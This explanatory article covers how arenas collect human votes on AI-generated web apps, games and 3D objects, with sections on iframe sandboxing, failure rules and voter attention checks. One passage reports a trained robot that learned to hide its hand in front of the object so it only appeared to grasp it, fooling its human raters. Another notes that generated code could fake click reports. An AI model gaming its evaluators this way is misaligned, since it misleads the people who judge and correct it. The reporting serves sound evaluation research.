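The five votes come from four pages. The best and worst pages each appear in two battles, and the middle two each appear in three. A model needs 50 comparisons to appear in the site's main charts, but it may reach that number with only about 20 pages. One page that happens to turn out well can win the model two votes, so a confidence interval that treated the 50 votes as independent would be too narrow.

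The two companies also give models different amounts of guidance. A Design Arena founder, posting as grace77 in *Launch HN*, wrote in August 2025 that the team kept its system prompts as bare as possible. WebDev Arena's long instructions gave every model the same tools and many of the same design rules. If a model ranks differently on the two sites, the instructions may be part of the reason.

### How an iframe keeps generated code contained

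The virtual machine protects the arena's servers while it installs, builds and serves the generated site, but the page itself then runs in the voter's browser. Most generated pages are harmless, but because visitors write the prompts, one of them could ask for a page that steals passwords or votes for itself.

Browsers have a basic defence against this, the same-origin rule. A page's origin is its protocol, domain and port, and a script may read or change another page only if both have the same origin. The iframe's `sandbox` attribute restricts a page further. According to WHATWG's *The iframe element*, part of the standard that defines HTML, a sandboxed page can't run scripts or submit forms by default, and the browser gives it an origin that matches no other page. The operator can restore individual abilities with keywords.

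| What the generated page does | What the frame must allow |
|---|---|
| Runs JavaScript | `allow-scripts` |
| Submits a form | `allow-forms` |
| Opens a new window | `allow-popups` |
| Captures the mouse, as many 3D games do | `allow-pointer-lock` |
| Downloads a file | `allow-downloads` |
| Saves data in the browser | `allow-same-origin` |
| Shows a simple pop-up dialog, such as "Delete this item?" | `allow-modals` and `allow-same-origin`, and the page must share the arena's own origin |
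| Fills the whole screen | `allowfullscreen`, a separate attribute |

Nearly every page in a web arena needs scripts, and many need forms. Without `allow-forms`, a to-do list whose "Add" button submits a form can look correct but do nothing when the voter clicks the button.

Same-origin access is the dangerous permission. If an arena serves a generated page from its own domain and allows both scripts and same-origin access, the page shares the arena's origin, so its scripts can reach the arena's page around it. They can delete the `sandbox` attribute from the frame that contains them and reload the generated page. The browser applies the sandbox restrictions when a page loads, so the reloaded page has none. Its scripts could then read the voter's account details or press a voting button.

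WHATWG recommends serving untrusted pages from a separate domain. With `allow-same-origin`, a page served this way keeps its own origin, which differs from the arena's, so it can save data but can't access the arena's page. WHATWG gives the example of an embedded map with both scripts and `allow-same-origin` enabled. Biome's code-checking rule *noUnsafeIframeSandbox (HTML)* reports that combination as an error wherever the page comes from, so a developer who uses a separate domain may reasonably override it.

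A separate domain also protects people who open a generated page directly, because the frame's `sandbox` attribute only applies when the page loads inside that frame. This matters on Code Arena, which gives visitors preview links to share. If a link led to an unsandboxed page on the arena's main domain, the page's scripts would run with the same access as the arena's own.

The two outputs in a battle should also have different origins from each other, which the arena can ensure by giving every output its own subdomain. If they shared an origin, two to-do lists that both saved their data under the name "todos" would overwrite each other's entries, and a script in one output could rewrite the other. Because the outputs are also separated from the arena's own page, the arena can't detect clicks inside the frames unless it adds code to report them.

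If a page fits in a single HTML file, an arena can skip the server and put the code directly into the frame's `srcdoc` attribute. A page loaded this way takes on the arena's own origin if the frame allows same-origin access, so the arena must leave that permission out. Without it, pages that save data in the browser won't work properly.

### How the frame can change the result

Suppose a model writes a to-do app that starts by reading saved items from the browser's storage. In a frame without same-origin access, the browser blocks the read and raises an error. If the code doesn't handle the error, the app may stop before drawing anything and leave the voter with a blank page, even though it would work in its own tab. A model that routinely handles storage errors therefore has an advantage that has little to do with how good its to-do app is.

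Pop-up dialog failures are harder to notice. As the table shows, a page on a separate domain can't display simple dialogs even if the frame has `allow-modals`. When a game tries to show "Play again?" in one of these boxes, nothing appears and the browser returns "no", so the voter sees a game that won't restart. An arena that has followed the security advice can't fix this with a sandbox keyword, but it can tell models in the system prompt to draw their own dialogs inside the page.

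The sandbox's restrictions also apply to frames within the generated page, so a hotel site with an embedded map may show an empty rectangle where the map should be.

Many sites switch between a phone layout and a layout for larger screens at a set width called a breakpoint. A common breakpoint is 768 pixels, which is also one of the defaults in Tailwind, the styling tool that WebDev Arena required. Inside an iframe, the browser measures the width of the frame, not the window. If a voter's window is 1,440 pixels wide, two equal frames get at most 720 pixels each, and less after margins. At that width, both pages show their phone layouts, with menus folded behind a button and columns stacked.

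Each page gets at most half the window's width, so the window must be at least 1,536 pixels wide to give both pages 768 pixels. Some designs show their full layout only at 1,024 pixels or more, which requires a window of at least 2,048. A voter who asked for a dashboard to use on a large monitor may therefore never see either model's large-screen layout. People with different screens can also vote on quite different versions of the same two pages, so an arena should store the frame's width with each vote.

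An operator can avoid the breakpoint by laying out each page at a width of 1,440 pixels and shrinking it to fit its half of the window. In a 1,440-pixel window, this halves the size of everything, so 16-pixel text appears at 8 pixels. The method works for comparing overall composition, but it works badly for anything the voter has to read or click.

**Outside resources.** Generated pages often load fonts, pictures or program libraries from other sites. These may fail to load because the model invented a picture's address, the arena's security settings block the other site, or that site refuses the request. WebDev Arena avoided some of these failures by telling models to use grey boxes instead of pictures. This was fair to both models, but voters couldn't judge how well either would have used pictures.

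Outside resources can also change after the vote. Code Arena saves a page's files, so the page can be loaded again later, but a font or library it fetches from elsewhere may have disappeared by then.

A browser sends each keystroke only to the part of the page that has keyboard focus. In a battle between two driving games, the voter has to click on one game before its controls respond, and click on the other to switch. Before the first click, the arrow keys may scroll the arena's page instead, and a voter who doesn't realise they need to click may think the games are broken.

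When a commenter on *Launch HN* asked what makes a good prompt for a game, grace77 shared one from a Design Arena user. The prompt was for an asteroids game in which two computer-controlled ships fight each other on a 500 by 500 pixel display, with no clicks needed to start or restart. Such a game works well in a small frame without keyboard focus, but it leaves out most of what people usually judge in a game, such as the controls.

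Two demanding pages in one window share a processor and graphics chip, so each can slow the other. Suppose a game moves a ball five pixels every time the browser draws a frame. At 60 frames a second, the ball moves 300 pixels a second. If a heavy 3D scene next to it cuts the rate to 30 frames a second, the ball moves only 150. The voter may blame the game for a slowdown that the other page caused. If both pages come from the same site, the browser may also run them in a single process. An endless loop in one can then freeze the other.

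An arena can reduce these problems by pausing one page while the voter uses the other. This is easy for a video and harder for a game, which has to resume exactly where it stopped.

**Loading time.** One page usually finishes before the other. Tizkova writes that even small delays build up and distort the votes, but gives no measurements, and E2B has a commercial interest in the claim because it sells fast start-up. The concern is still reasonable, because a visitor may explore one page thoroughly before the other appears. An arena that wants people to judge only the finished pages can hold back the faster one until both are ready. Code Arena shows both pages as they are being built, so visitors can see the difference in speed.

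### What to do when a page fails to build

Some generated pages won't run even if the arena's display works perfectly. For example, a model may import a package that doesn't exist or write code that won't compile. WebDev Arena left the judgement to voters, who, according to Epoch AI, still saw applications with errors. Other arenas might discard the battle, let the model try again or automatically count the failure as a loss.

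Discarding battles in which a page fails to work, rather than counting the failure as a loss, can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A makes more attractive pages than model B and wins 60% of their battles when both pages work, but A's pages fail 20% of the time and B's never do. A wins 60% of the battles if failures are discarded, but only 48% if they count as losses.

| Rule for failures | A's share of the counted battles | A's rating compared with B's |
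|---|---|---|
| Discard the battle | 60% | 70 points higher |
| Let A try once more, then count a loss | 58% | 53 points higher |
| Count a loss at once | 48% | 14 points lower |

If a broken page loses immediately, A wins 60% of the 80% of battles in which its page works, or 48% overall. A second attempt cuts its failure rate from 20% to 4%, assuming that one failure doesn't make another more likely. In practice it often does. For example, a model that imports a nonexistent package may import it again on the retry.

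Discarding failures judges a model only on pages that work, and it also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose half of all prompts ask for games, and model A fails on 20% of all prompts, every one of them a game. Discarding those battles lowers the share of games from 50% to 37.5%. The ranking then gives more weight to simpler pages, where fewer things go wrong. The coding arena BigCodeArena kept only conversations in which code had actually run and that met other conditions. Hugging Face's *BigCodeArena* reports that 4,731 votes remained from about 14,000 conversations.

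Design Arena's backup model may serve a similar purpose. If it replaces a model whose page has failed, the visitor still gets four pages to compare, and the original model doesn't lose a vote because of the failure. An operator who replaces failed models this way should publish each model's failure rate next to its rating.

The right rule also depends on what caused the failure. If the package server was down or the virtual machine ran out of memory, the arena should rebuild the same code, since the model's output wasn't the problem. If the code itself is faulty, asking the model for a new version gives it a second chance that its opponent didn't need. On WebDev Arena, the smaller model that copied some outputs into the form could also have caused the failure. An arena that saves the original code and the error messages can usually tell these cases apart.

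If a page fails because of a fault in the model's code, it is better to count it as a loss by default. Someone who asks for a chess game and gets an error message has a worse result than someone who gets an ugly chess game. A developer who can regenerate the page for a few cents might reasonably care more about the quality of the pages that work, and could adjust for that if the failure rate were published. When both pages fail, the votes give little evidence about which model is better.

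Build checks catch only some failures. A chess game can compile and load but still let a pawn move like a queen, and only a person who plays it will notice. In Code Arena, a model can also test its own work by running a command, reading the error and repairing the code before anyone sees the page, so votes partly measure how well the model checks its work.

### Frames, tabs, full screen and source code

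An arena doesn't have to show both pages at once. Each way of displaying them makes some differences easier to see and others harder.

| Display | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side frames | Visual differences are obvious | Narrow layouts and competition for the processor |
| One page at a time, with tabs | Each page gets the full width | Voters compare from memory |
| Full screen or a separate browser tab | Closest to ordinary use | Voters leave the comparison and may not return |
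| Source code | Programmers can check whether features are real | Most visitors can't use it, and it may reveal the model |

Side-by-side frames suit logos, colour schemes and simple landing pages, because people can look back and forth in a second. Tabs work better for a game or a full-width dashboard. With only one page visible, it is clear which one the keyboard controls, and the arena can pause the other. But someone who plays one game for three minutes before trying the other has to compare them from memory, which makes a small difference in smoothness hard to notice.

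Opening a page in its own browser tab removes the remaining effects of the frame, such as the limit on width. Storage and pop-up dialogs also work normally there, so a page that looked broken in the frame may turn out to be fine. But a voter who opens only one of the two pages in a tab will judge them under different conditions, so an arena that offers this option should encourage voters to open both that way.

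Seeing the source code helps voters judge apps whose appearance can mislead. A weather dashboard might display convincing temperatures that the model typed in, which a programmer could find in the code within a minute but other visitors might never suspect. Code Arena shows the code beside a live preview. For apps with a database, visitors can inspect that too, according to an Arena help page, so they could check whether the sign-up form on a members-only shop actually stores new accounts. Showing the code can also compromise anonymity, because a comment in it may include the name of the model that wrote it. And some voters may start rewarding tidy code when the person who wrote the prompt only wanted a working shop.

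A sensible design opens with both pages side by side and lets visitors see either page at full width with one click. Code Arena makes visitors preview both pages before the voting buttons appear, which at least ensures that each page has been on the screen.

Changing any of this on a live arena can shift the ratings even if the models stay the same. Wider frames, for instance, would help models that design mainly for large screens. Arena says it audits each interface change for effects on voting and compensates for them before updating the leaderboard. The cleanest way to measure such an effect is to randomly assign visitors to the old or new layout for a few weeks and fit the ratings separately for each group.

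## Does using the output change the vote?

An arena can let people judge a program by reading its source code, looking at a screenshot, watching a recording or using it. Each method reveals different faults. Suppose someone asks two models for a to-do app. Model A's app has neat cards and smooth animations, but it keeps the tasks only in the page's memory, so they vanish when the page reloads. Model B's app is plain but saves every task.

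| What the voter gets | What it is good for | Would the voter notice that A loses tasks? |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Checking that a feature exists | Yes, if they can program and look for the missing step |
| Screenshot | Layout, colours and text | No |
| Recording | Movement and the order of events | Only if the person who made it reloaded the page |
| Working app | Anything the voter thinks of trying | Only if they add a task and reload |

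A working app therefore helps only if voters test the right thing. Suppose 70% of people prefer A's looks, but everyone who reloads discovers the lost tasks and votes for B. If nobody reloads, A wins 70% of the votes and leads by 147 rating points. If one voter in ten reloads, A still wins 63% and leads by 92 points. The apps tie when about 29% reload, and B leads by 108 points if half do.

The arena also has to make the test possible. Each output needs its own reload button, because a voter who presses the browser's button may reload the arena's page and lose the battle. If the frame around the apps blocks browser storage, B's app can't save its tasks either, and even a careful voter sees no difference.

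### Running the code in BigCodeArena

BigCodeArena, which opened in February 2025, extends Chatbot Arena's format to code that runs. Voters see two anonymous answers and their running programs side by side. They can click and type in the programs, edit the code and run it again. The site supports ten languages and eight execution environments: React, Vue and plain HTML for web pages, Streamlit and Gradio for Python apps with a web interface, PyGame for games, Mermaid for diagrams, and an interpreter for programs that print results or draw charts. It shows the results only when both programs have finished running, so that speed doesn't influence the vote.

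In five months the site collected 14,123 conversations with ten models, from more than 500 IP addresses. The researchers kept 4,731 votes from conversations with at least two turns in which code had run. About 36% of the prompts were about web pages, 23% problem solving and 16% games.

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes how one visitor tested an event planner. The visitor first picked a date, entered a time and a video link, and made a dummy event to see whether the form worked. After asking for brighter colours and more emojis, the visitor created a fuller event and checked that it appeared in the list. A screenshot of the empty form would not have shown whether the form worked or whether new events appeared in the list.

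The researchers tested whether AI judges make the same choice as the human voter more often when they can see the results of running the code. Fifteen AI models each read the prompts and the two final answers from each conversation, then chose A, B or a tie. They did this once with only the code, and once with the results as well, such as printed output, error messages and a screenshot.

| AI judge | Agreement with voters, code only | Agreement with execution results | Change in points |
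|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7% | 66.2% | +7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 63.8% | +9.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.7% | 62.3% | +5.6 |
| GLM-4.5V | 53.0% | 55.2% | +2.2 |
| InternVL3-78B | 57.3% | 46.8% | −10.5 |

Thirteen of the fifteen judges agreed with people more often when they had the execution results, and the median gain across all fifteen was 5.3 points. Both InternVL3 models got worse, which the researchers attributed to unstable handling of text and images together.

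The gain depended on the task. Averaged over the thirteen judges that improved, it was about 14 points for diagrams, 7 for scientific computing and for problem solving, 5 for games, and 3 for web pages and creative coding. A likely reason is that a picture of a diagram or the printed answer from a program contains the whole output, while a screenshot of a web page or game shows only how it looks before anyone uses it. The judges couldn't click on anything.

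One battle resembles the to-do example. Two models each built a grid of lights that plays patterns, and model B's version saved the user's patterns in the browser's storage. The human voter chose B, as did 13 of the 15 AI judges when they had only the code. When the judges also had the execution results, including a screenshot, 12 chose B, so the screenshot didn't help them match the voter. B had other features too, such as a speed setting, so the storage may not have decided the vote.

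The experiment is much weaker evidence about human voters. The votes all came from conversations in which code ran, so there was no comparison group of people who saw only the code. AI judges agreed with these voters more after seeing some of what the voters saw. That could be because running the programs helped people find the better one, or because people simply chose the prettier screen.

Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to see the code, a screenshot or the working program for the same battles. They could then compare each group's votes with the verdicts of experts who had tested the programs thoroughly. Zhuo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often misjudged code they hadn't run, which is good reason to expect the code-only group to judge correctness less accurately.

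The BigCodeArena researchers asked two programmers, each with more than five years' experience, to judge 470 battles again. The programmers ran the code and had up to ten minutes to vote on each battle, without knowing the original result. They agreed with the original voters 80% and 86% of the time, and with each other 83% of the time, so the experts agreed with ordinary voters about as often as they agreed with each other. However, the original voters may have been unusually skilled, because the team had recruited 15 volunteer programmers to contribute.

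Many of the disagreements came from battles in which both programs worked but handled inputs or error messages differently. Each expert's preference depended on what they had tried.

### Voting from inside a code editor

People on BigCodeArena often test programs that they will never need again. In *Copilot Arena*, Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead collected votes from programmers doing their own work. They built an extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, that shows suggestions from two different models for continuing the code someone is writing, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top suggestion and Shift+Tab the bottom one, and the keystroke counts as a vote. A programmer who wants neither keeps typing.

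Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on ten models. The extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions in that time, roughly 390 for every vote.

These voters have a stake in the result, because the code they choose goes straight into their file. But they choose before running it. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, which is enough time to read a few lines but not to test them. Chi and colleagues propose that future versions also measure how much of the accepted code programmers keep, which would capture some of what they learn after running it.

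People chose the top suggestion 86% of the time. They took a median of six seconds to choose it and nine to choose the bottom one, so the choice wasn't pure reflex. The extension orders the suggestions randomly, so this habit doesn't favour any particular model, but it can hide differences between models.

For example, if 72% of votes went to the top suggestion whatever it contained, and the other 28% depended only on quality, the top suggestion would get 72% plus half of 28%, which is the observed 86%. If the quality-based votes favored one model 70% of the time, that model would win only 56% of all battles. The ratings in Copilot Arena are very close, with only 38 points between DeepSeek Coder in first place and GPT-4o mini in last. At that gap, DeepSeek Coder should win about 55% of battles between the two. The models may really have been that similar for this kind of work, or position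 may have hidden much of the difference.

The longer a pair of suggestions took to appear, the less often people voted by accepting one. Chi and colleagues therefore chose faster pairs of models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 seconds to 1.07. The extension waits for both suggestions before showing either, so voters couldn't tell which model had been slower. When Chi and colleagues adjusted the ratings for speed and length, slower suggestions did slightly worse, though the confidence interval reached zero, and longer suggestions had a clearer advantage.

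The models ranked differently in the editor than in chat. The editor ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and 0.48 with its general ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Its correlation with each of three fixed coding benchmarks was 0.1 or lower. BigCodeArena's ranking correlated at 0.68 with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking and at 0.50 with WebDev Arena's, where voters also use the finished pages. These figures are rough because each comparison covers at most ten models. With so few, a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from 0 to about 0.9.

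The gap may be due more to differences in the tasks than to how people vote. In Copilot Arena, every suggestion has to fit into a file that somebody is already working on, with a median of about 1,600 characters of surrounding code. In Chatbot Arena, only 40% of the coding prompts contain any code, and 2.6% ask the model to fill a gap in it. Chi and colleagues also found that win rates shifted far more between kinds of task, such as building a website and designing an algorithm, than between Python and other programming languages. Their results support testing models on realistic work, but they don't isolate the effect of voting inside an editor.

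### Turning a 3D object around

Voters can also inspect an output closely and still judge it by its looks. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) describes a site where people compare 3D objects that AI models have made from the same picture. Voters can rotate each object, zoom in, and switch to a wireframe view that shows the polygons making up its surface. The site also displays the polygon count. By 30 May 2025, 8,096 people had cast 123,243 votes on 19 AI models.

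Most of these AI models produce meshes, which are surfaces built from flat polygons. Three produce Gaussian splats, clouds of soft coloured blobs that blend into a solid-looking object. Splats look vivid, but they need more computing power, and few animation and editing programs can use them.

Splats rated about 84 points higher than meshes on average when each AI model counts equally. Weighting the models by their number of votes reduces the lead to 16.6 points, which corresponds to winning about 52% of battles. The weighted average is a poor guide because LGM, by far the weakest of the three splat models, received about 60% of the splat votes.

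TRELLIS allows a better comparison because the same underlying model can produce both formats. Its splats rated 78 points above its meshes, enough to win about 61% of battles. But the site shows the two formats in different viewers, and only the mesh viewer simulates lighting, so voters may have been reacting partly to the lighting.

Texture, the colour and pattern on an object's surface, made a bigger difference. AI models that add texture rated 144 points above those that don't, and won 57% of their battles, compared with 32% for the others. The models that add texture may also have produced better shapes, which would inflate the gap. Hi3DGen adds no texture but rated higher than several models that do.

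The most telling result comes from a leaderboard entry that takes objects made by the AI model InstantMesh and rebuilds them with a simpler, cleaner arrangement of polygons. Animators need this if, for example, a character has to bend an arm. The rebuilt objects rated 262 points below the originals, so they would lose about 82% of battles against them. Rebuilding prioritizes tidy structure over visual detail, and voters evidently preferred the detail, even though they could check the wireframe and polygon count.

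Ebert suggests that people notice colour and brightness almost at once, while judging structure takes deliberate effort that a quick vote doesn't encourage. That is plausible, but Ebert doesn't report how many voters opened the wireframe view. Voters may also have been right for their own purposes, since someone who wants a picture of a chair doesn't need tidy polygons. Ebert recommends a separate vote on structure in which people see only the wireframe.

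Another arena, described in *3DGen-Bench* (2025), relies less on voters to explore each object themselves. It shows each object in three videos that circle it completely. One shows the finished object, one the bare shape without texture, and one a colour-coded map of the direction each part of the surface faces. Visitors vote on five separate qualities before they learn which AI models they were comparing. They all see the back of the object and its shape without colour, but they can't zoom in on a suspicious detail.

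### The hand that only seemed to grasp

A fixed view can do more damage when the votes train the model that people are watching. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used votes to train simulated robots and programs that play video games. People compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and their choices trained a reward model that guided the robots and game-playing programs as they learned. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

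The researchers also tested single frames in place of clips, and found that the simulated robots would have needed significantly more comparisons to do equally well. A still picture can't show whether a robot in mid-air is rising or falling. But a computer cast the votes in this experiment, using the robot's true score, so the experiment measured how much information the clips contained, not how people respond to them.

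Human judges also struggled with very short clips because they needed time to understand the situation. In the game Q*bert, the program that learned from human votes never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think the clips may have been too confusing to judge.

OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. People voted for these clips, which reinforced the behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. A voter who could have moved the camera would have seen the gap between the hand and the object.

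In an arena that only ranks models, a misleading view of the output mostly adds error to the votes. Training on those votes makes the error worse, because the model produces more of whatever looks right to voters. If few voters reload a to-do app, training on their votes rewards the model for smoother animations but not for making the app save tasks.

### Faults that a short trial can't reveal

Even a voter who tries every button can miss some faults. For example, Code Arena's models can now build a members-only shop. A voter might sign in, look at the products and place an order without a problem, while the shop's server would send any customer's address to anyone who changed a number in the request. The voter would have to attack the shop to discover this, and few people would think of doing so or know how.

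Poor maintainability takes longer to appear. A program that repeats the same calculation in twelve places works until somebody changes the calculation and misses one of the copies. BigCodeArena voters could also vote separately on maintainability and efficiency, but a voter who has only used the finished program has little basis for judging either.

Whether a voter sees a rare failure is partly luck. If a program fails on one action in 100, a voter who tries ten actions has about a 10% chance of seeing it fail, and if it fails on one in 1,000, the chance is about 1%. Collecting more votes helps somewhat, because across thousands of battles some voters will see such failures and vote against the model, but it doesn't help with a security flaw that no voter would notice.

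Most trials are short. Of 5,557 sessions BigCodeArena recorded of people using the programs, 72% lasted 30 seconds or less, and 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. Sessions with PyGame, the environment for games, averaged 32 seconds, with about 21 key presses and five clicks. That is enough to see whether a game starts and responds to the controls, but rarely enough to reach a second level.

Trials this short become a bigger problem as models improve. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that public models are quickly getting better at the skills needed for AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. They base this on tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One of METR's measures is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model has a 50% chance of success. To estimate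 it, METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on it several times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*).

Checking a program is usually quicker than writing it, but as models become able to complete longer tasks, a 30-second trial covers a smaller share of the work.

Zhuo and colleagues propose AI judges that use an app instead of looking only at its opening screen. Such a judge could test each program for an hour and reload every to-do app. Its verdicts would still need checking against those of people who had tested the same programs as carefully.

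## How can an arena tell whether a voter paid attention?

An arena can record behaviour that tends to go with attention, but it can't observe attention directly. The record, called an interaction log, may include how long someone took to vote, which outputs were on the screen and what the person clicked. An attention measure is any sign, from the log or from a test question, that helps an operator judge whether a voter examined both outputs. *TraceMind* (2026), a study of people writing with AI, describes time on a page, scrolling and similar traces as "indirect and ambiguous proxies for user states".

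How much trouble an operator should take over this depends on how much damage careless votes do.

### Coin flips and first impressions

Suppose attentive voters prefer model A to model B 70% of the time, but 30% of all votes are coin flips. A gets 70% of the attentive votes, which is 49% of the total, plus half the coin flips, which is another 15%. Its measured win rate is therefore 64% instead of 70%, and its lead on the Elo scale is 100 points instead of 147.

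Larger leads shrink by a larger proportion. With the same share of random votes, a 10-point lead appears as 7 points and a 400-point lead as 226. Even a model that won every attentive vote would win only 85% overall, so no lead could appear larger than about 301 points. Voters who always pick the output in the same position, as some on Copilot Arena may have done, shrink leads in the same way.

If random votes are equally common in every pair of models, they shrink the gaps between models but don't change the expected order. They also make the order harder to establish. In this example, it takes about twice as many votes to determine with the same confidence which of two close models is better.

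The actual order can still change by luck. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, took 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models and replaced 10% of the votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one fell from 36th to 41st, one rose from 39th to 34th and one stayed 21st. The three together appeared in fewer than 10% of the battles, so each one's rank depended on few votes. The result is a reason to be cautious about middle ranks on a leaderboard with few votes per model, but it doesn't mean that 10% of careless votes would move a model five places on a leaderboard with millions of votes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the real share of careless votes on Chatbot Arena.

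Votes based on a first impression are more harmful because they skew the results in one direction. For example, attentive voters might prefer model B's apps 60% of the time because the apps work better, while voters who look only at the opening screen might choose model A's prettier apps 80% of the time.

| Who votes | B's share | B's rating compared with A's |
|---|---|---|
| Only attentive voters | 60% | 70 points higher |
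| 30% flip a coin | 57% | 49 points higher |
| 30% judge by the opening screen | 48% | 14 points lower |

B falls behind if more than a quarter of voters judge by the opening screen. Collecting more votes then makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

Opening screens predict votes fairly well. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Arena and Carnegie Mellon, trained a reward model on votes about games and gave it recordings of an AI agent playing each one. The reward model predicted the voter's choice 64.4% of the time from the first frame alone, and 69.3% of the time from about five seconds of play. This doesn't prove that voters ignored the rest of the game, because an AI model that makes a good opening screen may also write better games.

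### What each measure can detect

| Attention measure | What it can detect | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Time before voting | Votes too fast for anyone to have looked | It includes time spent away from the screen, and some differences are obvious in seconds |
| Visibility of each output | An output that never appeared on the screen | A voter may not look at a visible page |
| Scrolling | Voters who never reached the lower part of a page | Some pages fit on one screen, and people can scroll without reading |
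| Clicks and key presses | Voters who never tried the controls | Random clicking looks like testing |
| Playing time | Voters who skipped most of a song, video or game | A song can play while the voter is out of the room |
| Test pair with a known answer | Random choices | An easy pair catches only the most careless |
| Repeated pair | Voters who contradict themselves | Honest voters waver on close pairs, or remember their first answer |
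| Written reason | Voters who can't explain their choice | Writing takes effort, and an AI can do it |

Operators who use response time to detect inattention have to choose a cutoff. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), which collected decisions from people doing psychological tasks online, excluded records with a median response time below 200 milliseconds. It also excluded records in which the browser window lost focus more than five times, a sign that the person was switching to something else. The focus rule would work badly in an arena that lets people open each page in its own tab, because careful voters would switch tabs more often.

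A minimum time based on the median adapts better to different tasks than a fixed one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey about military AI, counted people as "speeders" if they finished in less than a third of the median time. On Copilot Arena, where the median vote took seven seconds, that cutoff would be just over two seconds. Chi, Hsu and colleagues required at least 60 seconds for votes on web apps, which would rule out nearly every vote on Copilot Arena.

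Slow votes aren't necessarily better. In *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction* (2025), people judged where someone in a picture was looking. Each person saw 45 test pictures and seven very easy ones as attention checks. Among the people who got every check right, slower answers were more often wrong, because people took longer over hard pictures and still got many of them wrong. In an arena, a slow vote may similarly mean that the two outputs were hard to tell apart.

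An arena could show voters a test pair, such as a working chess game beside a blank page, and see who votes for the blank page. Someone who picks a side at random passes one such test half the time and three tests 12.5% of the time. The results can also help correct the ratings without identifying any careless voter. If attentive voters always pass and careless voters pick at random, the careless share is twice the failure rate. A 15% failure rate then implies 30% random votes, and a measured win rate of 64% corrects to (0.64 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 70% among attentive voters.

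Using a blank page as one of the two outputs won't catch voters who judge by the opening screen. To catch these voters, the outputs should look the same until someone uses them. For example, an arena could show two copies of one game and make one freeze after ten seconds.

Survey researchers have used attention checks for years, but the same person often passes one check and fails another. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, re-examined an experiment in which people read one of two versions of an article about a Ku Klux Klan rally and said whether the rally should go ahead. The survey included four trick questions. One asked for the reader's favourite colour, but its instructions said to select both red and green. Between 69% and 81% of people passed each question, and the correlations between passing any two were only 0.41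 to 0.47. If each question had measured attention perfectly, everyone would have either passed all four or failed all four.

Nakamura and Imai show that three imperfect checks are enough to estimate how many people were attentive. Three pass-or-fail checks have eight possible patterns of results, and the shares of people with each pattern give seven independent numbers. These are used to estimate seven unknowns: the share of people who were attentive, and each check's pass rate among attentive people and among inattentive people. The method requires the checks to be independent within each group. An arena couldn't simply use time, scrolling and clicks as its three checks, because people who stay longer have more opportunity to scroll and click.

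**Repeated pairs.** An arena can show a voter the same battle again with the sides swapped. A voter who chooses at random will pick the same output again half the time. Suppose an attentive voter does so 80% of the time, because some pairs are close. If the arena requires voters to repeat their choice on all four of four repeated pairs, only 6% of random voters pass, but 59% of attentive voters fail.

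Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing each person's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, because people who disagree about individual answers often agree about which models are better. This could work with paid raters who judge hundreds of pairs, but Chatbot Arena's early data had fewer than three votes per person, far too few to work out how any one person ranks the models.

**Written reasons.** Zhao and colleagues also recommend asking voters to explain their votes, which may discourage and reveal careless voting. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large set of paid preference judgements in which raters had to justify 28% of their choices. The researchers removed more than 350 raters who had failed several quality checks.

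Some evidence suggests that raters' reasons are more informative than logs of their behavior. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 32 trained raters inspected pairs of chatbot answers, including what they looked at, for how long and in what order. The raters later watched replays and explained their thinking aloud. AI models then tried to predict each rater's other choices from a few examples. Adding the spoken reasons helped most, while adding the logs often made the predictions worse. However, the experiment tested whether logs reveal what a person likes, and logs that fail at this could still show that someone never opened the second answer.

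### Why clicks inside a generated page are hard to record

When a generated page loads in an iframe from another domain, the browser's same-origin rule stops it from accessing the arena's page, but also prevents the arena's page from detecting which buttons a voter presses inside the iframe.

The arena's own page can still detect whether each frame is on the screen, when the mouse pointer enters or leaves it, when keyboard focus moves into it, and whether the voter has switched to another tab. These signals can catch a voter who never touched the second app, but they can't distinguish one who played a whole game from one who only rested the pointer on the app.

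An arena can add a small script to each generated page before serving it. The script detects every click, key press and scroll, and sends a message about each one to the arena's page. According to Zhuo and colleagues, BigCodeArena logs the time of each action and, for clicks, the position relative to the size of the display, so researchers can reconstruct a session even if the voter resized the window.

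The arena's script sends these reports from inside a page that the generated code also controls. A game may intercept key presses before the script receives them, or load a new page that doesn't contain the script. In both cases an active player looks idle. The generated code can also report clicks that never happened, and the arena's page can't reliably tell these reports from real ones because both come from the same frame. Even without deliberate manipulation, accidents can hide a voter's activity, so an operator shouldn't delete a vote just because the log shows no clicks. The operator can compare the log with the signs visible from outside the frame. For example, the log is wrong if it records fifty mouse clicks but the pointer never entered the frame.

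### Listening data in Music Arena

A music arena can avoid this problem by supplying the player and recording every press of play and pause. Because music takes time to hear, the log shows roughly how much of each song the voter could have heard.

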